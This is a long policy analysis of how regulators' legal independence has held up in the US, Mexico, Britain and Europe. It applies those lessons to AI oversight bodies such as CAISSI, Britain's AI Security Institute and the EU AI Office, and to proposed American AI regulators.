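Cook's legal protection has kept her in office for more than a year after the first attempt to remove her. But the president controls the hearing, so her right to one will give her little protection unless judges also examine the reasons he gives afterwards. Other governors can see how much time and legal work a dispute with the president may take, even if they win.

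### Mexico's constitutional regulator

In 2013 a constitutional amendment created Mexico's telecoms regulator, the Federal Telecommunications Institute (IFT), as an autonomous body outside the government, so an ordinary law could not remove its independence. Candidates for its seven commissioner posts had to pass an exam, and two thirds of the Senate had to approve the president's choices. The dominant phone company, América Móvil, was controlled by the billionaire Carlos Slim, and in 2014 the IFT imposed stricter rules on it than on its competitors.

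President Andrés Manuel López Obrador, who took office in 2018, argued that Mexico's autonomous bodies cost too much and served private interests. To abolish the IFT, he needed two thirds of the votes in both houses of Congress and the approval of most state legislatures. He lacked those votes in the later years of his term, but he could weaken the institute by not nominating new commissioners. By 2022, three of the seven seats were empty and the institute had only an acting president.

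The constitutional protection failed after López Obrador's party, Morena, and its allies won a much larger majority in June 2024. That November, under his successor Claudia Sheinbaum, the Senate voted to abolish the IFT and six other bodies by 86 to 42, the narrowest possible two-thirds majority. The state legislatures quickly approved the amendment, and it took effect in December.

In Mexico, a 2025 law moved most telecoms regulation to a new commission within the government's digital agency and promised the commission technical independence. Mexico's trade agreement with the United States and Canada probably helped to preserve some separation, because it requires a telecoms regulator independent of telecoms companies. However, only the other two governments can formally enforce that requirement, and they have many other disputes with Mexico. The Mexican state also provides internet access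 through its electricity company, so the new commission is part of a government that competes in the market the commission regulates.

### A change of chair in Britain

The British government needed no vote to replace the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which investigates mergers and anti-competitive behaviour. Marcus Bokkerink had led its board since 2022. The Labour government wanted regulators to do more for economic growth, and in January 2025, well before his term was due to end, it replaced him with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business. Gurr's appointment was temporary at first. Bokkerink stepped down, so ministers never had to prove in court that they had grounds to dismiss him.

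Ministers had a reasonable case for choosing the chair. The CMA's chair leads its board, but by law independent panels, not the chair, decide in-depth merger investigations. An elected government may also want a regulator to take more account of growth, and in May 2025 the government published guidance asking the CMA to do so. Published guidance is easier to defend than the sudden removal of a chair, because Parliament and the public can read it and object.

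The CMA kept its legal powers and its chief executive. In October 2025 it used a new digital markets law to give Google's search business and Apple's and Google's mobile platforms a special status that allows the CMA to impose conduct rules on them. The change of chair therefore did not stop the CMA from acting against large technology companies, though it may have been less strict than it would have been under Bokkerink.

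EU law might have made his removal harder if Britain had still been a member. A 2019 directive protects decision-makers at national competition authorities from being dismissed for properly performing their duties. In Britain, a parliamentary majority could repeal any equivalent protection.

### Hungary, Spain and the limits set by European law

The Hungarian parliament elected András Jóri as data protection commissioner in 2008 for six years. After Viktor Orbán's party won two thirds of the seats in 2010, it adopted a new constitution that replaced the commissioner's office with a new authority in January 2012, ending Jóri's term almost three years early. Orbán's party had enough votes to change any Hungarian rule, but it could not change the EU law that required data protection supervisors to be completely independent.

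The European Commission sued, and the EU Court of Justice ruled against Hungary in *Commission v Hungary* in April 2014. The judges accepted that a country may reorganise its supervisory authority, but held that it must still respect the term of the person in charge. They reasoned that if governments could use a reorganisation to end a term early, a supervisor might obey the government in advance to avoid losing the job, which they called "prior compliance". Jóri had less than six months of his term left by then. He did not return to office, and the new authority and its head remained.

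Spain's government merged its telecoms regulator with the competition authority and several other regulators in 2013. The government said one large body would cost less and make more consistent decisions. The merger ended the terms of the telecoms regulator's president, Bernardo Lorenzo, and a board member, Xabier Ormaetxea, who both challenged their dismissal. Spain's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether EU telecoms law allowed it.

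The Court of Justice ruled in October 2016 that a country may merge its telecoms regulator with others if the new body is still competent, independent and impartial. But a merger alone does not justify dismissing board members early, and national law must protect them during the change. A government could, for example, let them finish their terms on the new board. Lorenzo and Ormaetxea later joined the merged regulator's board, so they gained more from their case than Jóri did from his.

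In both cases the law protected officials' terms better than it protected their organisations. That limit is sensible because a country may have good reasons to redesign a regulator, and protecting officials' terms makes it less tempting to use a merger to remove them. But this protection exists only in fields where the EU requires regulators to be independent.

### Slow change in Portugal

A government can also change a regulator's position without appearing to attack it. The political scientist Susana Coroado found that repeated amendments to the laws governing Portugal's regulators slowly changed their position. Portugal adopted a general law on regulators in 2013, when international lenders were demanding stronger regulatory independence in return for a bailout. The law gave board members six-year terms that governments could not immediately renew, and it restricted dismissal.

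Parliament amended the law in 2017, after public anger about pay at the aviation regulator, and later budget laws changed it again. The finance ministry's spending controls have at times applied even to regulators funded mainly by industry fees. Each change can have a reasonable purpose, such as limiting high salaries, and some amendments may strengthen a regulator. But their combined effect is easy to miss because each attracts less opposition than abolition would.

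### Which protections held

| Regulator | Main protection | Whose agreement the government needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission | Statute allowing dismissal only for cause | The Supreme Court's, once a commissioner sued | Commissioners removed and their protection struck down |
| US Federal Reserve | Similar statute, which the Court upheld on historical grounds | The courts', if the governor challenges the cause | Governor still in post, with a second attempt under way |
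| Mexico's telecoms regulator | Constitution | Two thirds of both houses and most state legislatures | Abolished, with its work moved into the government |
| UK competition authority | Statute, with a chair whom ministers appoint | Nobody's outside the government | Chair replaced, with legal powers intact |
| Hungary's data protection commissioner | Fixed term and EU law | Two thirds of parliament, but the EU court objected | Term ended early, and the commissioner did not return |
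| Spain's telecoms regulator | Fixed terms and EU law | Parliament, but the EU court set conditions | Merger went ahead, and two dismissed members joined the new board |
| Portugal's regulators | General law on regulators | Parliament, by an ordinary majority | Regulators continued under repeatedly amended rules |

A protection's legal rank mattered less than whether its opponents could change it. Mexico's constitution ranks above any statute, but Morena and its allies eventually had the votes to amend it. Hungary's government could rewrite its own constitution but not EU law. Statistical work on veto players suggests the same. The seven cases were chosen for their differences, so they can't show how often any protection works.

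The speed of the courts also mattered. An American judge blocked Cook's dismissal within about two weeks. The Court of Justice took more than two years to rule on Jóri's removal and three years to rule on the Spanish removals, by which time the new authorities were well established. A court can protect a regulator's current decisions by keeping an official in post during the case, but a ruling that comes years later mainly deters the next government from removing officials.

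### Threats that leave no trace

All of these disputes became public because a government went ahead with a change, and in several of them an official resisted. A regulator that drops an investigation after a minister's threat usually keeps its leader, budget and legal powers. Researchers who study only dismissals and abolitions therefore miss cases in which a threat alone stopped an investigation.

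This kind of selection can make strong protection look worse than weak protection. Suppose the governments of two countries each have 100 disputes with regulators. In the first country, regulators have little protection and give way in 90 disputes, and the government tries to dismiss eight of the ten who resist. In the second, regulators have strong protection and give way in only 40, and the government tries to dismiss 15 of the 60 who resist. The second country would have almost twice as many attempted dismissals, even though its regulators gave way less than half as often.

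Judges in Europe and the United States have recognised that threats can influence officials without being carried out. The Court of Justice raised this concern when it warned of "prior compliance". In *Cook*, Roberts wrote that if a governor could be removed for any alleged misstep, the governor would think about that when deciding how to vote. In 1935, the justices similarly doubted that an official would stay independent of someone who could dismiss them at will. The Supreme Court has now accepted that risk for most American regulators in return for clearer presidential responsibility.

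Abolition can be a stronger threat than dismissal because it puts everyone's job at risk. The head of a regulator may be willing to lose their own job over an important decision, but not to lose hundreds of colleagues' jobs or many years of work. The threat is credible only if the government could get the necessary votes. López Obrador's plans to abolish autonomous bodies were far less dangerous to the IFT while the opposition could block a constitutional amendment than they were after the June 2024 election. Even when abolition is unlikely, the threat can drive away staff and discourage good candidates from applying.

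An attack on one regulator may also influence others. In March 2025, two months after replacing the CMA's chair, the British government announced that it would abolish the Payment Systems Regulator and move its work to the Financial Conduct Authority. Although merging two financial regulators can be a reasonable simplification, the heads of other agencies almost certainly noticed both decisions, and any caution they felt would not appear in a record of dismissals.

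Researchers can look for this caution by comparing a threatened regulator's decisions before and after the threat with those of a similar regulator that nobody threatened. Delayed reports, withdrawn cases and unusually small fines could all be signs of it. Monthly records are especially useful, as they were for the EPA in the early 1980s. A regulator may also become more lenient because companies have started to behave better, and internal emails and confidential staff surveys can help show why its decisions changed.

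The same comparison is needed when a government abandons an attack on a regulator, as many did in Rangoni and Thatcher's study. Some of those governments probably met too much opposition, but others may have stopped because the regulator had already given them what they wanted.

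## How today's AI oversight bodies hold up

The bodies that oversee AI are too new for most of the tests researchers apply to regulators, but their legal position can already be described, and it is mostly weak. Testing institutes, such as America's CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, examine AI models and report what they find, but cannot order a company to do anything. Regulators, such as the European Commission and the national authorities under the EU's AI Act, can demand documents and fine companies. A minister who controls either kind of body controls information, and one who controls a regulator can also influence which companies it punishes.

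| | CAISSI (United States) | AI Security Institute (Britain) | AI Office (European Union) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of body | Testing institute | Testing institute | Regulator |
| Legal basis | No founding statute | No founding statute | Commission decision of 2024 and the AI Act |
| Parent | Commerce Department | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | European Commission |
| Who appoints and removes the head | The department | The department | The Commission |
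| Budget | Up to $10 million in 2026 | About eight times as much | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Staff | A very small team | More than 100 technical staff | More than 125 in 2025 |
| Power to compel access to models | None | None | Yes, for models on the EU market |
| Who controls publication | The administration | The department | The Commission, within confidentiality rules |

None of the three has a head with for-cause protection. On Gilardi's index of formal independence, the two testing institutes would score about zero. Their records in 2026 still differ a great deal.

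### CAISSI's changes of name and mission

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and put it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The institute's early work included draft guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models. SIIA, a software trade association, commented on that draft in a letter to the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly (*Request for Comment on NIST 800-1*, 2024).

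In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI safety agency the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how the change shifted the emphasis away from safety. In March 2026 a NIST presentation (NIST, 2026) listed five focus areas for the centre, including spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI and tracking competition with China. Two of the five concerned security, and none mentioned safety. In autumn 2026 the centre took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "AI".

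The mission statement in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* names the centre as industry's main contact in the government. Its tasks include testing models for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. These tasks conflict when a test finds a danger in an American model, because foreign regulators could cite the result as a reason to restrict the model. The nuclear standard that the IAEA applied to Japan was meant to prevent this mixture of promotion and oversight.

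The technical work has changed less than the name. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published on 24 November, the centre asked for comments on draft guidance for measuring uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using a model. The institute was studying a similar question about misuse in 2024.

### Three directors and two long vacancies

According to EA Crux Project's wiki *US AI Safety Institute*, Kelly became director in February 2024 and left in February 2025, a few weeks after the change of president. The centre then had no permanent director for about 14 months. In April 2026 the Commerce Department hired Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, but he was out of the job in less than a week. Officials pushed him out because he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration, according to Washington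 Post sources cited by Сизов (2026) in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*.

A government may have good reason to keep people from judging their former employer's models, and barring Burns from decisions about Anthropic would have dealt with that conflict of interest. His career was public knowledge when the department hired him. Britain's institute gave senior posts to former OpenAI employees, and a small testing body has few other places to find people who know how these models work. If the Post's sources are right, Burns lost his job because of a political quarrel rather than his conduct in the post.

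His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July 2026 after about three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, but an official said everyone had understood the appointment to be interim, according to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still vacant in November.

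The centre's turnover rate (TOR) rests on three permanent or nominally permanent directors, who served as follows:

- Kelly, February 2024 to February 2025: 1.00 year
- Burns, less than a week in April 2026: 0.02 years
- Fall, April to July 2026: 0.25 years

The average is 0.42 years, which gives a TOR of 2.4, far above even the 0.93 of Argentina's central bank.

This figure is very weak evidence because it averages only three tenures. Leaving out Burns, who hardly started, lowers the rate to 1.6. Leaving out Fall instead, as an interim appointee, gives 2.0. The formula also ignores the vacancies, and counting three departures in the 34 months since Kelly's appointment gives about 1.1 a year. All these rates are high, but they differ by more than a factor of two depending on choices that nobody can settle from the data.

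The other measure, political vulnerability (VUL), is even less useful here. The government has changed once since the institute began, and Kelly left within six months of that change. If her departure counts as the change of head, VUL is 1, the highest possible value. If the head changes only when a successor arrives, VUL is 0, because her successor took 14 months to arrive.

Of the departures, only Burns's looks clearly political, and that judgement relies on anonymous sources. Kelly's fits the common pattern of appointees leaving when a new administration arrives, and Fall's may have been a planned handover that came early. The long vacancies should worry medium-term observers more than they do, because an acting head who already runs a whole agency has little time for a small unit inside it and no mandate of their own to defend.

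### The end of published evaluations

In June 2026 the administration told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading AI models, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026). Members of Congress began asking for an explanation in August. In November *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

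That description is slightly too broad. The centre's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, several days after the reported instruction. According to NIST, the centre had also evaluated DeepSeek V4, another Chinese model, in April. It still issues guidance on how to run tests. The missing reports are therefore mainly about the leading American models, which are also the ones most Americans use.

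Some secrecy is defensible, because a detailed account of how well a model can break into computer systems may help attackers choose their tools. A report on a Chinese model with downloadable weights reveals little that attackers could not learn by testing the model themselves. The pattern is therefore consistent with a real security policy, but it is equally consistent with a wish to publicise the weaknesses of Chinese products and keep quiet about American ones. A short public summary without the dangerous details would have served the security aim and left less room for suspicion.

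Whatever the motive, the administration broke no law. The centre has no statutory right to publish, so one instruction was enough to end its most visible work. Because its budget and legal powers did not change, its score on an index of formal independence would have stayed the same.

### Closeness to the White House

In about April 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who runs the science policy office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays an article in The Information. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration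 had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

Critics fear that political staff will alter or tone down findings that the technology industry dislikes. Informal reporting lines add to the problem because, unlike published ones, they may leave no record that Congress can use to ask who gave an instruction and when.

Supporters of the move argue that closeness to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre lacks both. Its counterpart in Britain has about eight times its budget, although the leading AI companies are mostly American. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of a bill to put the centre into law, called even $20 million a year "insufficient". Prominence matters because an independent body cannot make anyone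 safer if nobody consults it. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate the repair of software flaws. Сизов notes that the announcement did not name the centre among the participating agencies, although cybersecurity is one of the centre's main subjects. A White House official also said the staff had to be moved because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

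The argument is stronger on prominence than on money. Congress decides the centre's appropriation, which the Associated Press still reported as $10 million in November, more than six months after Lutnick's invitation. An increase may yet come, since six months is a short time in budget politics. Prominence of this kind also depends on one president's interests. The EPA's research became more exposed to the administration's priorities when it moved into the administrator's office. The centre's scientists could gain readers but lose some of their freedom to choose what their work contains.

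The White House has meanwhile set up other structures for AI. Four officials lead its Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, coordinates AI policy across the government. The centre therefore has to compete for influence with several groups that are closer to the president and that he can reorganise at will.

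### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's institute has no more legal protection than CAISI. It began as a government taskforce in 2023, became the AI Safety Institute that November, and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose ministers could close or merge it without a vote. In November 2024, then technology secretary Peter Kyle said legislation would put it at arm's length from ministers, but it still has no founding statute.

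The department also promotes AI. On the day it renamed the institute, it announced an agreement with Anthropic about using the company's models in public services, and it later signed similar agreements with OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute tests models from all three. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, became the prime minister's adviser on AI in 2025 while keeping her post at the institute, so closeness to the head of government is not unique to the United States.

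The British institute has nevertheless kept publishing. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it described finding ways round the safeguards of every system it had tested, which companies would not have wanted to publicise. The report mostly gave results for the industry as a whole and did not rank companies, so no single company was embarrassed. The institute has also taken part in joint exercises with the American centre.

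Neither institute has legal protection, so the difference between them, that one continued to publish and the other largely stopped, must have another cause. Money may be part of it, because a team of more than 100 specialists is harder to ignore than a handful, but the simplest explanation is that British ministers have so far wanted the reports to appear, and their successors may not. The British institute's freedom is also untested by a hard public case, such as a damaging result about a model that the government has just bought for its own offices.

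### Who grants access to unreleased models

Testing is most useful before a model is released, when the company can still fix a problem or delay the release. In Britain and the United States, companies decide whether to allow testing at this stage. They can also decide how long testers have, which version they see, and whether to remove the model's safeguards so that testers can measure what it can do without them.

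At Britain's AI summit in November 2023, leading companies agreed in principle to let governments test new models. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of them had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute access to models before release. Access has improved since then, but the early delay shows that an oversight body relying on voluntary promises depends on companies choosing to keep them.

The American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. In 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The agreements cover joint research and testing before and after release. By then the institute had renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives, so a cabinet member as well as the companies helped set the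 terms of testing.

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The White House completed the framework in August but did not publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September. Democrats in Congress were still asking to see it in October, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under freedom-of-information law and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The refusal letter came from the office of the national cyber director, one of the two officials CAISSI's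 senior staff are supposed to report to.

Without the text, nobody outside the government and the companies can tell whether the testers may share what they find or what happens if a company ignores a serious warning.

Voluntary access also gives companies some leverage over the testers. A company that dislikes a report can offer less time or an older version next time, without explaining why. Credit rating agencies faced similar pressure because their customers could go to a rival. The pressure on the institutes is weaker because companies do not pay them and also benefit from cooperating, since government testers find flaws for free and their involvement reassures customers. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support, which suggests that it sees some benefit in the centre's work.

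The administration's newer arrangement relies on companies even more. In September 2026 Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. On 3 December the White House said that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will resemble that of the rating agencies much more closely.

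### Export controls on Anthropic's models

The American government's strongest action against an AI model came from the Commerce Department, not from a testing institute or a regulator. On 12 June 2026 the department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. It lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, after Lutnick said he was satisfied with the company's security plans, and the models returned on 1 July.

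Export controls normally apply to what leaves the country, but they can also cover giving controlled technology to foreigners inside it. A company that cannot check every user's nationality may therefore have to switch a product off for everyone. The government can also impose these controls quickly. The department can require a single company to get a licence without first publishing a rule, and the 2018 law behind the controls exempts such decisions from most of the usual requirements for public comment and court review.

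If Mythos and Fable were dangerous, this speed was valuable, because CAISSI could only have asked Anthropic to withdraw them, and an independent regulator with a duty to hear the company first might have needed weeks. But the public has no good way to judge whether the two were dangerous. Сизов calls the directive obscure and notes that CAISSI was not at the centre of the episode. The administration was already in dispute with Anthropic, and two months earlier it had reportedly pushed Burns out because he used to work there. It would have issued the same order whether it had a real security concern or wanted to put pressure on the company.

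Japan's nuclear regulator also stopped a company from using something expensive when it refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart. It applied published standards and decided after a review that the owner could follow and respond to. By contrast, Anthropic's customers did not learn what the danger was or what the company had changed to end it.

The episode may also have made the government's voluntary requests harder to refuse. OpenAI at first limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, and it had a strong reason to agree after watching a rival lose its best products for more than two weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now licenses models in practice, although the June order disclaims any licensing requirement. On that reading, the United States has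 a powerful AI regulator, but that regulator is a cabinet minister who can decide case by case without publishing a standard.

### The EU AI Office

The EU has put its strongest powers into law. The AI Act gives the Commission sole responsibility for enforcing its rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The Commission does this through its AI Office, which it set up in 2024. The rules began to apply to new models in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

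The Commission can now demand documents from a company. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through the company's software interfaces or to the source code. It can then order the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If a company breaks the rules or refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can challenge these fines at the EU Court of Justice.

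These powers are weakest before a model is released, which is when the voluntary agreements are most useful. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service, so a company could argue that the AI Office has no right to examine an unreleased model. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 partly fills this gap. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. The signatories promised to send the AI Office a report on the risks of each of their most powerful models by the time of release.

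The AI Office is part of the Commission department responsible for digital policy, not an independent agency. Its director is an ordinary senior official, whom the Commission can transfer or retire "in the interest of the service". The Commission, whose members are politicians, decides on fines. The AI Office also promotes AI. When the Commission organised it in 2024, it set up units for innovation and for robotics research alongside those for AI safety and for compliance. NISA, by contrast, had an identity separate from the people in its ministry who promoted nuclear power.

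The Commission has other advantages. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, so a national minister who wants to protect a local AI company has to persuade the Commission. It has also spent decades enforcing competition law against large companies, including American ones, and Rangoni and Thatcher found that its enforcement of EU law helped protect national regulators from their own governments.

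No comparable body protects the AI Office from the Commission. The main risk is probably that the Commission would weaken AI enforcement in exchange for better trade terms. It negotiates trade for the EU, and in August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules, in his view, harmed American technology companies. The commissioners who would have to approve a fine on an American AI company would know that European carmakers might lose access to the American market as a result. A regulator with no role in trade could leave the trade consequences to others.

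The Act contains one partial safeguard, a scientific panel of independent experts that can send the AI Office a formal alert if it thinks a model poses a serious risk. The alert gives the Commission grounds to investigate but does not oblige it to. It also creates a record, so if the Commission ignored a warning and an accident followed, the commissioners could not claim they had not been warned.

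### Article 70 and the national authorities

National authorities enforce most of the AI Act's other rules, such as those on AI systems that help select job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Article 70 required each country to name at least two kinds of authority by August 2025, but many governments missed the deadline. A notifying authority approves the organisations that certify high-risk products, and a market surveillance authority checks systems in use and can act against those that break the rules.

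These authorities must use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". They must have enough money and equipment, and enough permanent staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. Governments must report to the Commission every two years on whether these resources are adequate. Few regulators are covered by a reporting duty like this. One in England would have made the Environment Agency's losses harder to overlook, though a government can always describe a small budget as adequate.

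Article 70 gives the people who run the authorities much less protection. It sets no minimum term and no limits on dismissal, and it does not stop a government from choosing a body inside a ministry. EU data protection law, by contrast, requires complete independence, and the Court of Justice decided the Hungarian case on that requirement. The Court might read a similar protection into Article 70, but the weaker wording provides less basis for doing so. The Act is stricter about some sensitive uses, including AI for policing and border control, for which countries must choose their data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions of independence.

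Spain created its AI supervisor, AESIA, in 2023, before the AI Act was final. The agency has its own staff and legal identity, but it is attached to the digital ministry, and its founding decree makes the state secretary for digitalisation and AI its president. The state secretary is a political appointee who usually leaves with the government, so a change of government usually gives AESIA a new president. The same official is also responsible for promoting AI.

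Italy assigned AI oversight to two existing government agencies. A law of September 2025 made the Agency for Digital Italy the notifying authority and gave market surveillance to the National Cybersecurity Agency. The prime minister appoints the head of the cybersecurity agency and can remove them. Its first director, Roberto Baldoni, resigned in March 2023, less than five months after Giorgia Meloni's government took office, and the government replaced him within days. This change is the kind that VUL measures, although one case cannot establish a pattern.

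Italy's data protection authority wanted the new role and was more independent than the cybersecurity agency the government chose. Parliament elects the authority's four members for seven-year terms that cannot be renewed, and in 2023 the authority temporarily stopped ChatGPT from operating in the country. The government can defend its choice on grounds of technical skill, since a cybersecurity agency employs more engineers than a privacy regulator does. But the choice also denied more power over AI to a regulator that had already shown it would block a popular AI product.

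Lithuania gave market surveillance to its communications regulator, RRT, which has existed since 2001. EU telecoms law guarantees the heads of such regulators a term of at least three years and allows their dismissal only if they no longer meet conditions set in advance by law. The Spanish telecoms officials who lost their posts in a merger won their case under earlier rules of this kind. Telecoms law would therefore give RRT's head protection against a minister angered by an AI decision, which the AI Act itself does not provide. RRT's age may also help, since Maggetti found that older agencies tended to be freer from politicians.

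The drawback of this choice is that a telecoms regulator has to find specialists in a field it did not previously cover, and its leaders may treat AI as a sideline to telephone networks. The protection also covers the regulator's leaders but not its new task, so if its decisions on AI became inconvenient, the Lithuanian parliament could move market surveillance to a ministry agency by ordinary law and leave every official in post.

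## Proposed AI regulators tested against the evidence

In Lithuania, European rules protect the officials but not their new work on AI. A regulator created for AI alone would avoid that weakness. Americans proposed several such regulators in 2026, from a cabinet department to a private body funded by AI companies. None of these proposals has become law, but evidence from older regulators can help answer five questions about each: who would appoint its leaders, who could dismiss them, who would fund it, who could withhold its findings and who could abolish it.

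Under *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president could dismiss the heads of most of the proposed regulators. Congress can no longer protect the heads of a federal agency that writes binding rules or punishes companies, and a regulator with power to block an AI model would almost certainly count as one. The Supreme Court exempted the Federal Reserve because of its long history, which an AI agency would lack, as Mukunda (2026) points out in *AI has no future without credible regulation*. He also describes a personnel policy, completed in February 2026, that lets the administration remove protection from dismissal for about 50,000 career officials. Opponents are challenging the policy in court. If it survives, a president could dismiss the specialist who found a model unsafe as well as the agency head who signed the report.

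### Three designs inside the government

In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes a commission of five, including a chair, because a group deliberates more and brings in more views than a single person. The commission would be able to investigate, demand regular reports from AI companies, write rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders against catastrophic threats. Sunstein leaves open whether it should license models. He would prefer it to be independent but thinks Congress probably lacks the power to make it so.

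Without that independence, having five members protects the commission less than it seems to. A president could dismiss the members from the other party, as Trump did at the Federal Trade Commission, and the remaining members would know why. Sunstein also suggests that the law might require AI companies to fund the commission. That would avoid a yearly vote on its funding, but the companies should have no say in the rate they pay. He would have the commission report on AI's dangers within 90 days of its creation, possibly in classified and public versions. A president would find it hard to miss that deadline without anyone noticing, but it applies only once.

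The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The president would choose its secretary with the Senate's consent and could dismiss the secretary at any time. Only Congress can abolish a department, but a president can shrink one drastically without Congress. In March 2025 the Department of Education announced that it would cut about half of its roughly 4,100 staff, and that July the Supreme Court let the dismissals go ahead while a lawsuit continued.

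A separate department, unlike CAISI, would at least not have to promote American technology abroad. The bill's ban on superintelligent AI might also last better than the department, because it would remain law under a secretary who disliked it. Limits on central bank lending similarly worked better than rules about the governor's job. Someone would still have to enforce the ban, and a judge would need a definition of superintelligence precise enough to recognise a breach.

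John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, wants an office with the power to block a model's release. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis dismisses it as "an implementer wearing an oversight badge", since its head would work for the president too. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants a similar federal agency, modelled on the aviation regulator, the FAA, and able to stop a release from the agency's first day. But the FAA had the power to stop the 737 MAX and lacked the engineers to know that it should. If an office could block models without published standards, outsiders would also understand its decisions as little as they understood the Commerce Department's decision in June to make Anthropic withdraw its models.

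Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, so Thune will lose control of the Senate's agenda in January. But Trump posted in September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and any of these designs would need his signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

### A standards body modelled on FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. It is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that sets and enforces rules for that industry under a public agency's supervision. Firms that sell securities to the public generally must join. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

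Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* in July 2026. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, though he does not settle who would choose them. Industry would provide most of the money, because specialists and computing power are expensive. Companies would at first share their most advanced models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. The body would decide which models are advanced enough to test. It would initially consult the companies about its tests but should later write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass.

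The money could pay for expert staff, which the FAA lacked. Mukunda doubts that a researcher earning $1.5 million will take a $150,000 government job when the government offers neither prestige nor security. A private body could pay more because it doesn't have to follow civil service pay scales. A president also can't simply dismiss FINRA's board, although he can dismiss the SEC commissioners who supervise it.

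The same money is the design's main weakness. FINRA has thousands of paying members, so it can offend any one of them without risking much of its income, while an AI body would have only a handful. If three companies shared the cost equally, each would provide 33 per cent of the body's income, more than twice the share of its lenient supervisor's income that Washington Mutual provided. During the voluntary stage, companies could also decide what the testers saw. FINRA requires its public board members to outnumber those from the industry, but Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* of "composition drift", in which the public members' own interests gradually move the board away from public priorities.

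FINRA's record also includes failures that have little to do with who funds it. A review that FINRA commissioned in 2009 found that its staff had received several warnings between 2003 and 2005 about Allen Stanford's bank, which turned out to be a huge fraud. Staff did not pursue the warnings properly, partly because they were unsure whether the bank's products were securities, and so whether FINRA had authority over them. An AI body that could test only "frontier" models would face similar doubts whenever a danger came from a cheaper model below the threshold.

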